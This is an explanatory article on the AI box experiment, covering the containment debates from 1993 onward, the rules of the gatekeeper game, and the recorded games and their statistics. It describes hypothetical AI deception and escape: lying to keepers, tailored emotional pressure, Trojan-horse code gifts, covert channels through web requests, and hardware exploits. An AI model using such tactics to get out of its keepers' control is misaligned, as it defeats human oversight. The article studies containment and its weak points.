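# The AI box experiment: its rules and results, and the shift from containing a system to containing information

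## The idea of a sealed AI and the objection to it

The AI box experiment is a role-playing game for two people who talk by typing. One plays an artificial intelligence confined to a computer, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can release it. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, first played it in March 2002 to answer people who thought a dangerous AI could do no harm while its makers kept it locked up.

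Those people had in mind an AI box, an arrangement that isolates an AI from the world except for a few restricted channels. A channel is any route by which information passes into or out of the box, whether or not the builders intended it. In the version at the start of Yudkowsky's web page on the game, the AI runs on sealed hardware and can affect the outside world only through one communications channel to the programmers who built it. The programmers talk to it, study its answers, and let it out only once they are convinced it is safe.

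### Why anyone would want a box

The box appeals most to someone who expects to build a very capable machine before knowing how to tell what it will try to do. Engineers usually find out whether a thing works by running it and fixing what goes wrong, which is a poor method for a machine that might do something irreversible on its first run. A box is meant to make trial and error safe, so that nobody has to work out beforehand how to give a machine good goals. The programmers can watch the AI and, if they notice a bad design, switch it off and lose only that machine. They can also use the AI while it is confined, because it can still produce a proof or a drug design for a person to read before acting on it.

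An oracle AI, a narrower idea related to the box, is an AI whose makers allow it only to answer questions. *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) gives "AI-in-a-box" as another common term for it, and the two ideas usually appear together. But a box limits an AI's connections, while an oracle design limits what the AI does. A question-answering system on the open internet is an oracle without a box, and a boxed AI that isn't an oracle may be free to start conversations, make offers and plead for its release.

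Both ideas leave open some channel to a person, because a machine that emitted nothing would be safe but useless. The AI boxing entry on the community website LessWrong lists two challenges for any such scheme: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing its keeper to let it out. Better hardware and software help with the first, but do much less to stop a keeper who has decided to release the AI.

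### Arguments over confinement before 2002

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made the best-known early objection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium held that March. He started from a remark by the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Good thought that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had passed over the disturbing question of what happens if the machine is not docile. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's answer was to surround the machine with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine its results and use them safely.

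Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and compared it to being locked in your house with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that within some years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. At that ratio, ten years of your thought would take about five minutes on the masters' clock. The prisoner in this analogy is faster than a human being but no cleverer. Vinge called that "weak superhumanity" and expected a mind that was better, not just faster, to be profoundly different.

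The analogy illustrates the objection but does not prove it. Speed gives the prisoner time to think but no extra information about the masters. It also makes every experiment on them slow, since a reply that takes a master one minute to type keeps the prisoner waiting for nearly two years. The masters may also decline to act on any of the prisoner's advice. Vinge's argument applies to people who want to use what comes out of the box, and that includes nearly everyone who would pay to build one. In the story, the masters follow advice that looks good to them, and the prisoner gets out as a side effect, without anyone agreeing to the release. Armstrong argues from the same premise that an AI able to reason a thousand times faster than a person would have better social skills, because it would have time to think through each of its replies.

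Vinge also objected to Drexler's rules. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition between people would then favour the unrestricted machines.

Five years later the subject came up on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would take humanity beyond its present limits. Much of the argument took place within a few hours on 9 December 1998, in a thread titled *Singularity: AI Morality*. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested creating many AIs, observing how they treated one another in contained environments, repeatedly selecting those whose behaviour people judged moral, and releasing those whose good behaviour seemed stable. Yudkowsky replied that any AI that could safely be put in a contained environment was not the sort anyone needed to worry about. He added that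 with real superintelligences, Hanson's scheme would guarantee that at least one of the many went mad and broke out. His first claim comes close to settling the question by definition, since any AI that stayed in its box would not count as the worrying sort. His point about numbers is stronger, because a selection scheme needs many candidates, some of them bad by design, and the containment has to hold against the worst of them.

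Brian Atkins, another subscriber, found it far-fetched that an AI would escape no matter what its keepers did. Atkins described a corporation that builds a superintelligence to beat its rivals and keeps it in a physically secure room, with no link to the internet or other computers and very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. Billy Brown had already posted a list of reasons to doubt such plans. Brown said that nobody had ever written an operating system without a serious security flaw, and that an AI would be a better programmer than its guards. People would also need some contact with the AI to learn what it was like, and it could use that contact to talk someone into releasing it, to bribe them, or to give away valuable programs that contained "seeds of itself". It might persuade a court that it was a person held as a slave, or win over reporters. Brown had come up with this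 list in fifteen minutes, and asked what something far more intelligent would think of.

Atkins's secure room deals fairly well with the items on Brown's list that involve hacking. It does nothing about the staff, and little about the gift of a useful program, which somebody may carry out of the building on purpose while the original machine stays in the room.

Dan Fabulich argued that the AI need not break through any defences, because it will work out that it is in a box that people can open, and then it has only to convince a few of them. Yudkowsky gave four reasons in the same thread. First, software is never fully secure, and even Java, a programming language designed with security in mind, had turned out to have a flaw. Second, the brain has elaborate machinery for persuasion, and a mind that understood this machinery could exploit its weak points; "it only needs one human" to make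 an opening that the AI can then widen. Third, the AI might exploit physics, since attackers could already extract secrets from hardened chips by using radiation to cause errors in their arithmetic. Fourth, he guessed that a tolerably safe software enclosure would slow an AI down a thousandfold, enough to let less scrupulous groups build AI ten years earlier.

The thread's participants had no data, and the figures were guesses. They disagreed about the burden of proof. Atkins wanted to know concretely how the AI would get out of a well-run facility. Yudkowsky conceded that any one of the four problems might not arise, but held that no sane person would bet the planet on none of them arising.

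The argument moved on to SL4, a smaller mailing list about superintelligent machines, where subscribers were debating the merits of an "AI jail" by June 2001. One of them pointed out that a jail for a useful AI would come under pressure even if the AI never manipulated anybody, because visitors who had come away with a cure or a fortune would demand more, as would their followers and the jail's own directors. The game grew out of this list. Yudkowsky explained there in July 2002 that it was aimed at the plan, proposed by various people, to build an AI and not let it out until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", his word for an AI that is reliably good for humans.

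Unlike a plain lock, that plan makes persuasion the test for release. A safe AI would try to convince the gatekeeper that it is safe, and so would an unsafe AI that wants to leave. Both would send much the same kind of message over the same channel, and the more persuasive AI is more likely to be released, whatever its goals. A gatekeeper can keep the box shut by resolving never to be convinced, but that abandons the plan, which was to release a safe AI eventually.

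### The two claims

Yudkowsky opened his announcement of the game to the list on 6 July 2002 with an imaginary dialogue, which also heads the web page, and the question "Does this conversation sound familiar?" One speaker proposes the sealed hardware with its single channel. The other answers that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman AI, one well beyond human ability, would talk its way out because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker cannot see how talk could make anyone open the box against their will, and says that a person can always just say no.

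Yudkowsky called both positions "very strong" claims. The first is that a transhuman mind can "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The second is that of a sceptic whose mind is made up and who says, in Yudkowsky's wording, "I can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade me".

Both sides accept that the gatekeeper can keep typing "no". The reply in the dialogue is that the AI would make the gatekeeper *want* to let it out, so the disagreement is over whether a gatekeeper who resolved beforehand to refuse would still refuse after several hours with a much better mind. "I can't imagine it" is weak evidence on that question, because it reflects only the arguments the speaker can think of, and the AI is assumed to be able to think of others.

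But the case for takeover also has a gap. It depends on the assumption that an AI much more intelligent than we are could find words that work on a particular person. Those words may not exist, just as even a perfect chess player has no winning move in a lost position. If no sequence of sentences would move some people on some question, extra intelligence will not help the AI, and nothing in the 1998 or 2002 discussions rules such people out. Yudkowsky could point to known weaknesses in the brain that leave people open to persuasion, but he could not show how far a superior mind could exploit them.

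The AI also needs only one gatekeeper to give way once, while the box works only if every gatekeeper holds out in every conversation for as long as the AI exists. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-chosen gatekeeper has a 1 percent chance of giving way in any one session, and that sessions are independent. After a hundred sessions, the chance that the box is still shut is about 37 percent. So a reader can reject the talk of taking over minds as overblown and still doubt the box, because one bad decision by somebody is enough, and Vinge's prisoner did not even need anyone to decide to release it.

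### The proposal, the game and the thought experiment

People use "the AI box" for three separate things, and much of the confusion in later arguments comes from sliding between them.

The proposal is to build an enclosure, restrict its channels to the outside, and appoint a gatekeeper. A subscriber named Colin Hales objected that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never be in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to go on arguing for variants, such as sealing a whole laboratory as a larger box, or training an AI with exposure to the outside and boxing it afterwards. He thought all of these would be moot if one could show that the humans could not keep the AI in. That conclusion is too hasty if the box is one safeguard among several. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, grants that researchers regard boxing as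 a low-quality solution to AI safety, but argues that effective confinement can still stop some treacherous AIs when their makers use it as an additional measure.

The thought experiment is to imagine what would happen if a superhuman AI talked to a determined gatekeeper through a text terminal. Everything the dialogue says about transhuman minds is part of this thought experiment. It could not be run in 2002 because no such AI existed.

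Two people can play the game in an afternoon, under rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after playing it twice. It stands in for the thought experiment on the reasoning that if a mere human can talk a resolute person into opening the box, a far better mind could do so too. A human player's failure, however, shows little about what a superhuman mind could manage. Yudkowsky also distinguished the game from role-playing for its own sake. He told the list that both sides should have a fair chance of winning in role-playing, whereas in the experiment it would have been "a fair answer to the question" if the AI's side had turned out to have none. The word "experiment" slightly overstates what the game is, and Yudkowsky's own page describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

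Writers still confuse the game with the thought experiment. In a 2025 article on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, The Spectator wrote that Yudkowsky "ran a thought experiment" in 2002. He actually ran the game, with real people playing both roles and ten dollars at stake in the first round.

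## The 2002 games and their rules

Nathan Russell, the first gatekeeper, played in March 2002, and David McFadzean played in July. Yudkowsky played the AI both times, and both gatekeepers let it out. The handicap, which the AI party (the person playing the AI) pays the gatekeeper if the AI stays in its box, was $10 in Russell's game and $20 in McFadzean's. Each gatekeeper reported the result himself. A sceptical wiki entry, *AI-box experiment*, dates Russell's message to 8 March and McFadzean's to 5 July.

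Yudkowsky described how the bets came about in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), an essay on attempting things that look hopeless. The first opponent found it hard to imagine any words that would make him go against something he had strongly resolved to believe. The second, a better-known figure in the community, heard about the first result and said it proved nothing, since he was still convinced that Yudkowsky could not talk him into opening the box. Yudkowsky asked him whether he also believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him, and agreed to play only after he had thought seriously about it and said he couldn't imagine anything it could say that would.

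Yudkowsky later made this a policy, playing only against people who advocated a box for transhuman AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded. This limited the game to people whose claim was in dispute, but it also drew the gatekeepers from a small circle that already took superintelligent machines seriously. Such people may find it easier than a stranger would to treat typed words as coming from such a machine.

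McFadzean did not let the AI out within the agreed two hours. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that the game lasted about four hours in all. McFadzean could have stopped after two, left the AI in its box and collected his $20, but he kept listening. By then the AI party had persuaded him at least that the conversation was worth continuing.

The players agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. The full protocol came after the second game. Yudkowsky says that in both games he voluntarily followed the AI party's half of it, which consists of restrictions that protect the gatekeeper. He also says he wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half, which mostly protects the AI party. If his account is right, he won both games under restrictions he had imposed on himself, with little more than the two-hour minimum to stop a gatekeeper from ignoring him.

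### What the AI party may not do

The AI party may not use real-world bribes or threats. The AI can offer the gatekeeper "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain" within the story, but the person playing it can't offer $100 after the game, have somebody else pay it, or hire thugs. Yudkowsky grants that these tactics would be creative, but they would test what people do for money or out of fear, while the dispute is about what an AI can do with text. The rule helps the gatekeeper, since a modest bribe would outweigh a ten-dollar handicap.

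The ban on offering "real-world considerations" is ambiguous. Several people who commented on the 2008 essay guessed that Yudkowsky had won by stepping out of the role-play and arguing that a publicly reported release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, which was worth far more than $10. One reader objected that this argument breaks the ban. Another thought it was within the rules, because the AI party arranges no payment and only points to a consequence that would follow anyway. The wording allows both readings, because a "consideration" can be a payment or a reason, and all of Yudkowsky's examples are bribes and threats. He has said that he did not violate the spirit of the experiment and that there was "no super-clever special trick", which makes the guess less likely but does not quite rule it out.

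Release must also be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in reply to some other question does not count, and neither does a mistake that would be disastrous in reality. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, "the Gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device", meaning a machine that builds things at molecular scale. He concedes that this is something "a real AI could obviously use to get loose", but the AI party "will still not be considered to have won" unless the gatekeeper deliberately decides to open the box. His other example is "input-only" access to the internet through ordinary requests for web pages. Such access isn't really input-only, because the address in each request can carry a message to whoever runs the server.

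The blueprint rule greatly favours the gatekeeper, who can accept a blueprint that destroys the world and still collect the handicap. Yudkowsky justifies both restrictions by saying that the claim he was defending was about taking over a mind. A gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint has misjudged the engineering and may be as determined as ever to keep the box shut. The rule therefore tests persuasion strictly, but it defines escape oddly, and that definition affects what the game assumes about containment.

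### What the gatekeeper must accept

The gatekeeper has to talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time and can't, in Yudkowsky's example, ignore the screen and listen to classical music until the time runs out. The AI also can't lose before that time is up unless the AI party concedes, so the gatekeeper can't announce that the AI's hardware will be destroyed if it pleads for freedom. Both rules help the AI party. Without them, a gatekeeper could win by not reading, and the game wouldn't test persuasion.

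The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. This rule is the gatekeeper's strongest protection, because they can answer every argument by saying that the AI is played by a man at a keyboard and that they will get $10 for keeping it in the box. A gatekeeper who remains willing to do this for two hours cannot lose.

The AI party has a matching freedom, which Yudkowsky calls the primary rule of the experiment. Within the other constraints, the AI party may try to take over the gatekeeper's mind by any means and need not observe the ethics of ordinary persuasion. The AI may lie, because the keepers of a real boxed AI would have no guarantee of its honesty. Even a telephone call in which the AI party swears that the AI is honest may be a tactic. If a real emergency requires the two players to trust each other, the AI party can concede.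 Yudkowsky expressed second thoughts about this freedom in the discussion below his 2008 essay, where he wrote that gatekeepers probably had not understood what going "all-out" against them would mean, and that there "wasn't really informed consent".

Several rules deal with facts inside the story. The gatekeeper may not stall by demanding things that nobody can simulate, and the AI party supplies the result of any test or inspection. If the gatekeeper examines the AI's source code, the AI party decides what the gatekeeper finds, on the assumption that the AI is advanced enough to rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. The AI party may also specify how the programmers built the AI, so the gatekeeper can't declare that it was coded to kill people. These rules help the AI party less than they seem to, because the gatekeeper is free to disregard all of this. Yudkowsky gives "I don't care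 how you were built, I'm not letting you out" as one example of a legitimate answer.

By default, the gatekeeper plays someone who knows the AI project intimately and knows at least as much as the person playing the role does about the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence. Gatekeepers can therefore use everything they have read about dangerous AI. Players who want a more exotic setting, such as a gatekeeper who is the President of the United States or an AI decoded from an interstellar signal, should discuss it in advance.

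There is only one gatekeeper, who has both the physical ability and the accepted right to release the AI. Yudkowsky notes that with lax security a real AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but he treats that as a different question. The gatekeeper may bring up advice from imaginary friends and ask the AI to refute it, but may not consult real friends or send the AI to a simulated committee. Excluding the janitor helps the gatekeeper, while the other restrictions help the AI party, who has to persuade only one person, without that person getting a second opinion. Yudkowsky justifies these restrictions by the sceptic's original claim, which was "I can't imagine how" an AI could persuade *me* and did not mention committees.

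When the players disagree about the protocol, the gatekeeper decides, although the AI party may argue for a different interpretation. Michael Wiik had asked on the mailing list what would happen if the AI party lied about keeping to the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the AI party couldn't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, because there is no win until the gatekeeper personally sends the message announcing it. He added, "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself." Yudkowsky also suggests that the players publicly announce the game and the handicap beforehand, and that the loser (the gatekeeper if the AI gets out, otherwise the AI party) report the outcome. This helps prevent one player from falsely claiming a win, but it doesn't stop two players from agreeing to deceive everyone else.

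### How the rules settle a demand for a cancer cure

In an invented game, Anna is the gatekeeper and Ben is the AI party. Anna types that she won't release the AI unless it gives her a cure for cancer. Ben doesn't need a real cure. He can type that he is giving her one, and both of them must then treat it as real. Anna replies that she tested it and all the patients died. The rules don't allow this, because the AI party supplies the test results, and Ben answers that the patients recovered. She asks for a week to think, and he types that the week has passed. She tells him to put his case to the hospital's ethics board. That breaks the rule against committees, but she may say that a friend on the board suspects a trap and require Ben to respond.

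Every ruling so far has gone Ben's way, but he is no closer to winning. Anna thanks him for the cure and says that the AI is staying in the box. He protests that this is unfair because the AI has met her condition. Under the rules, she can still refuse, even for a poor reason or no reason at all.

Ben then changes tactics and reveals that the cure is a living organism that carries the AI's designs into every laboratory that grows it, so the AI has in effect been free for days. This may be true in the story, and a real gatekeeper in Anna's position would have failed badly. Under the rules, the escape doesn't count because Anna never decided to let the AI go, and if Ben disputes that, Anna settles the dispute. When the two hours are up, she says no once more and he owes her $10.

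Ben could make almost anything true in that game, but he could not dictate Anna's decision. To win, he would have had to make her want to release the AI, through those invented facts or something outside them, even though she knew she could refuse. The AI party may have no way to do this, and Yudkowsky was ready to accept such a result as an answer.

### The proposed variants

Yudkowsky's page also lists variations on the game that other people might test. He warned that these would take much more time than the basic game and that he could not run them himself.

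Most of the variations change who guards the box. A committee of real gatekeepers could replace the single one, and the AI party would have to convince all of them or a majority. Alternatively, one gatekeeper could play a whole committee. Another version puts the gatekeeper in the position of a janitor, who can free the AI but has no right to do so. In the most elaborate version, each committee member can physically release the AI, but they have the right to do so only when they act together. The AI may talk secretly to any member, who may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely.

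These arrangements could produce very different results from the same people. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three gatekeepers has an independent 20 percent chance of agreeing to let the AI out. If the AI needs all three, it gets out 0.8 percent of the time. If it needs a majority, it gets out about 10 percent of the time, and if any one of them can open the box, about 49 percent. Real committee members would not be independent, since the first one to be convinced could help persuade the others. Still, a committee is safer than a single gatekeeper only if no member can open the box alone.

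Prisons illustrate the same point, and they came up in Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment* on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase. Anders Sandberg, a researcher and an early participant in the mailing-list discussion, posted there as Arenamontanus and passed on a colleague's counterexample to the game. Prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, and very few get out that way. A guard works inside a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyalty, so a prisoner who wins over one guard still has to get past the rest of the system. Sandberg doubted, though, that anyone could prove such a system secure against a superintelligence. Byzantine Laser added that a guard at the front door has little interest in a particular prisoner's case, and guessed that the AI would win much less often against three researchers than against one. The comparison is a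 fair criticism of anyone who treats the game as a test of a well-run facility, but a weaker criticism of the game itself, which Yudkowsky aimed at individuals who trusted their own resolve.

In the "Trojan Horse gift" variant, which reverses the blueprint rule, the AI can also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a gift that lets it out. A third-party judge follows the chat and decides whether this has happened. Sandberg had raised the subject in July 2002, when he suggested running the game as a role-playing scenario, perhaps with a committee and an audience. He said his own gaming group had just accepted a proposal from a "posthuman with bad reputation". Yudkowsky agreed that a role-playing version would probably have to allow such escapes. Sandberg then sketched limits to keep it from becoming a contest in invention. The AI could only exchange information. It could give people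 code and suggest that they run it, but it could not run the code itself or stop them from examining it for back doors, for years if necessary.

The judge would still have a difficult job. In the basic game, the gatekeeper knows whether they decided to open the box, but here the judge has to decide whether a hypothetical gift, which neither player could design, would have passed inspection. The ruling would depend heavily on what the judge already believed about the powers of a superintelligence.

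Two further proposals concern the strength of the gatekeeper's resolve. One replaces the handicap with an even bet, so that a gatekeeper who opens the box pays the AI party. With $10 on each side, releasing the AI costs the gatekeeper $20, the $10 paid out plus the $10 not won, compared with $10 under the original terms. Yudkowsky joked that the AI party hardly needed a larger handicap, though later gatekeepers did put up their own money. The other proposal came from Hal Finney, a subscriber who was impressed by the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were firm, but he wanted to know what they thought would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed a public conversation beforehand, in which outsiders could question the gatekeeper and supply reasons for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest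 it the next time. It would improve the experiment by putting the gatekeeper's starting position on record without revealing anything about the game.

### Secrecy and the complaint against it

Neither player may ever reveal anything that happened in the game except the outcome, unless both consent. Yudkowsky gives two reasons. First, players who know nobody will read the conversation need not worry about embarrassment, whether over the AI party's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy. Second, people who read how a gatekeeper gave way would say that they wouldn't have been convinced by *that*, and would go on believing themselves safe. When a subscriber asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied, "Still secret. That's part of the point." He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a joking comparison to the master password that gives full control of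 a computer.

Secrecy helps the AI party within the game, since future gatekeepers can't study the arguments that worked. It helps Yudkowsky's side of the wider debate even more. Some people who read a transcript and said they would have held out would be fooling themselves, as he feared, but others would be right. If Russell gave way to an argument that works only on somebody with his particular beliefs, a reader without those beliefs has good reason to feel safe from it, but secrecy keeps that reader from finding out.

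The harsher complaint is that outsiders can't check whether the games took place as reported. One reader of the 2008 essay wrote "I defy the data" and described how two people could easily fake a result, with the AI party sending the gatekeeper $500 and promising another $500 for announcing a release. Ron Garret asked how anyone could know that a participant who vouched for the games existed. Another reader searched for five minutes and found traces of Nathan Russell in other sources, which makes an invented gatekeeper unlikely but doesn't rule out collusion between two real people. On the Eclipse Phase forum, a poster who identified as a scientist raised the same doubts, and Sandberg replied that he knew some of those involved and found them "very sincere". He said they might be wrong or biased, but he had a hard time believing that Yudkowsky would make it up.

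Fraud is probably the lesser worry. Even if everyone was honest, outsiders don't know how the gatekeepers understood their task. A reader called Silas argued that the real contest depended on "secret rules", the assumptions that each gatekeeper brought to it. One gatekeeper might ask whether he himself would open the box with $10 at stake, while another might ask what a conscientious scientist in the story would do. The second might feel bound to release the AI because his character would, and to give up the money for the sake of playing properly. A release would be reported the same way in either case. Outsiders also can't rule out the argument about publicity, which would persuade a gatekeeper to report a release without showing that a real AI could get one.

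There is also a safety argument for publishing. The scientist on the forum wrote that anyone who had found a way to talk a determined person into releasing an AI ought to want the method known, and a much later comment on the 2008 essay gives two reasons. If the method exploits a particular human weakness, people need to know about it to guard against it. If it is one of a great many methods, an AI party can use another next time and loses little by disclosing the first. The argument is strong for a general weakness but weaker if the method consisted of two or four hours of pressure tailored to one man, as Yudkowsky's only hint suggests: "I just did it the hard way." A transcript of that might teach future gatekeepers little and greatly embarrass both players.

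The games could have been less secret without being published in full. Sandberg thought that the secrecy "obviously should go", but would have allowed players to black out sensitive passages. Neither game in 2002 had a third party following the chat, as Yudkowsky's own Trojan Horse variant does. Such a person could read an ordinary game in confidence and confirm that the gatekeeper had started out determined not to release the AI, had argued only within the fictional scenario and had really changed his mind.

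Sandberg pointed out that without one, academics can cite the games only as anecdotes. Yudkowsky also calls the evidence anecdotal on his page, and leaves it to readers' philosophy of science whether such evidence is better than none. It could be for his narrow purpose of answering people who couldn't imagine being persuaded, since a single honest counterexample can undermine such a confident claim. Two reported releases give a reader who trusts the players good reason to stop treating "I can always just say no" as a guarantee. They don't show how often a resolute gatekeeper would give way, or what would persuade one to.

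## Later games, and what is known about persuasion by text

Yudkowsky played three more games after 2002, this time for large sums. People had begun offering him money, $5,000 in his example, if he could persuade them to let him out. As he explains in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, these challengers were curious about the game but did not seem sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them, which was his usual condition for opponents. The money tempted him anyway. He checked that they could afford to lose it, won the first game, lost the next two and stopped. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he wrote.

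A commenter who claimed to be a gatekeeper Yudkowsky had beaten later described going in intending to ignore the stakes, mainly to see his methods. The same commenter predicted that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to win, such as money or reputation. Both of his losses did come in games for large sums, but five games are too few to establish the pattern. If the stakes made no difference and his three wins fell at random among the five games, he would win both small-sum games 30 percent of the time.

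Yudkowsky was more optimistic. He described a harder version in which the gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED". He thought he would still have a decent chance, for a big enough stake, against somebody who believed a box could contain an AI.

### Games by other players

Justin Corwin played the longest known series. According to LessWrong's entry on AI boxing, he played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and persuaded many but not all of them to open the box. In a comment on *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a 2013 post by another player, Tuxedage, a reader described a series that sounds like Corwin's, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". The reader recalled that the gatekeepers were probably from outside the LessWrong community, and that all of them released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian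 woman, who considered artificial intelligence immoral and refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. If this is accurate, the release rate was very high, but people who had never claimed they could hold out are an easier test than Yudkowsky's opponents.

Tuxedage, a LessWrong member, wrote the fullest accounts of what playing the AI involves. Tuxedage first played in January 2013, under Yudkowsky's rules, and lost to a gatekeeper called MixedNuts. The game lasted five hours and produced about 14,000 words. Tuxedage had spent many hours planning it and had asked people who knew MixedNuts about his personality. MixedNuts had given the AI a 3 percent chance of winning. Afterward he felt "sad and sorry" and thought he would probably have lost if the game had not been played over text chat.

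In September 2013 Tuxedage played gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, another LessWrong regular, and won after 80 minutes by persuading the AI to stay in the box. Tuxedage then changed the rules and played the AI against SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won all his earlier games. Tuxedage read Yudkowsky's rules as letting a gatekeeper type "k" after every message while browsing other websites. The revised rules required the gatekeeper to consider and answer what the AI party wrote, and banned doing anything else at the same time.

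These changes suited Tuxedage's plan, which was to present arguments faster than SoundLogic could weigh them. The script had 30 to 40 approaches, of which seven or eight at most would fit into the time. Tuxedage had researched SoundLogic's opinions and temperament, tailored most of the material to him, and relied on emotional pressure as well as reasoning. SoundLogic let the AI out, which cost him $40 on top of the $20 he had paid to play.

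When other users later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by the decision, he replied in the comments on Tuxedage's post that, after a fair bit of thought, he did not. He didn't consider it a momentary lapse, though. He suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase" that lasted quite a while, by the end of which a real AI would have escaped.

MixedNuts read the log of this game and confirmed that nobody had broken the rules, a check that the 2002 games lacked. He was not independent, since he belonged to the same chat channel and had played Tuxedage himself. Still, his confirmation makes it less likely that the game involved a bribe, or an appeal to the publicity value of a release, than if only the two players had seen the conversation.

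Many people then asked to play, and Tuxedage accepted the two highest bids, at $300 for a game and another $750 for a release. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that Tuxedage lost both games. The first gatekeeper, Alexei, worried that the AI party could invent a backstory that would oblige him to open the box, so Tuxedage agreed to let him decide the facts of the story instead. Alexei won after two and a half hours, but said he had come close to losing a couple of times and believed he would have lost under the original rules.

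The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours after studying Tuxedage's earlier posts. This player recognised the main tactic just in time and thought there was a large chance they would have given in without the posts. That supports the safety argument for disclosure, because Tuxedage had published no transcript, only a general description of how to play the AI, and even that seems to have helped the gatekeeper resist.

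Tuxedage took it as a reason to disclose less. In October 2013, Tuxedage won again as the AI, over Skype against a player named DEA7TH, and announced the result in *All of Tuxedage's Comments + Replies* without a write-up. Tuxedage's published tally of three wins and three losses includes the win as gatekeeper, so the record as the AI is two wins and three losses.

In 2015 a player who posts as pinkgothic won as the AI and published the conversation with the gatekeeper's consent. The two had to reconstruct part of it from memory. They played for up to two and a half hours under Tuxedage's rules, with no money at stake. Pinkgothic was a hobby role-player who expected to lose, and the gatekeeper had put the AI's chance of winning at zero. The AI's character was well-meaning and asked to be released from a confinement it found hard to bear. Pinkgothic thought it mattered that the gatekeeper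 was immersed in his role, because this made it difficult for him to step out of the story and refuse. Silas had suspected that something similar happened in the 2002 games.

One reader of the log responded partly as Yudkowsky had predicted, insisting that they would never do what this gatekeeper did if there were any worry that the AI was unfriendly. But the same reader found the game very convincing evidence that *somebody* would let a boxed AI out, so publishing the log strengthened Yudkowsky's case, at least for this reader.

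*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a loss to a housemate named Ra. Datawitch had at first dismissed the challenge because losing seemed impossible. The two typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours before Datawitch opened the box. They played for no money because $20 meant nothing to Datawitch, a well-off software engineer, and Ra could not easily afford an amount that would matter. They told a few friends about the game but did not announce it publicly, and they have kept its content secret. Datawitch doubts that any of this affected the result, but Tuxedage had advised gatekeepers never to play against friends, who know them better and can more easily win their sympathy.

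| Date | AI party | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Outcome | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Three people, unnamed | Thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals | Outcomes only |
| By 2013 | Justin Corwin | 26 games, players unnamed | Unknown | Many releases, some refusals | Overall result |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | None reported | Refusal | Testimony and general advice |
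| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | AI party conceded | Short account |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 for a release | Release | Testimony; MixedNuts read the log |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for a release | Refusal | Testimony from both players |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for a release | Refusal | Testimony; Alexei read the log |
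| October 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | None reported | Release | Outcome only |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Release | Log, with a gap |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Release | Gatekeeper's account, without the content |

Several other LessWrong members posted about losing as the AI, one of them in a game played for karma, the site's reputation points. Another player, Khoth, published an approach that apparently worked once, though it seems to have exploited the literal wording of the rules.

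### What the record can show

Counting the 2002 games, Yudkowsky won three out of five. If every win rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), and each game was an independent trial with the same unknown win rate, there is a 95 percent probability that his win rate was between about 22 and 88 percent. He could therefore have been a player who would lose most of his games in the long run or win nearly all of them. On the same assumptions, Tuxedage's two wins in five games as the AI give a range of about 12 to 78 percent.

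These ranges are wide, and they account only for chance. They also depend on the five gatekeepers being a fair sample of a larger group, but all five had sought out the game or at least agreed to play it. Tuxedage estimated that about twenty people wanted to be gatekeepers for every one willing to play the AI, so the few AI players could choose their opponents, and Tuxedage chose by price.

Reporting is uneven as well. A commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper and never written about it, and wondered how many others had done the same because the result seemed predictable. If, for example, AI parties won 5 percent of games, and players reported every release but only a tenth of the refusals, readers would hear of five releases and nine or ten refusals per hundred games. They would think that the AI gets out about a third of the time. The published logs are skewed the other way.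 By 2013, Tuxedage had seen at least four or five complete logs, all of them gatekeeper wins.

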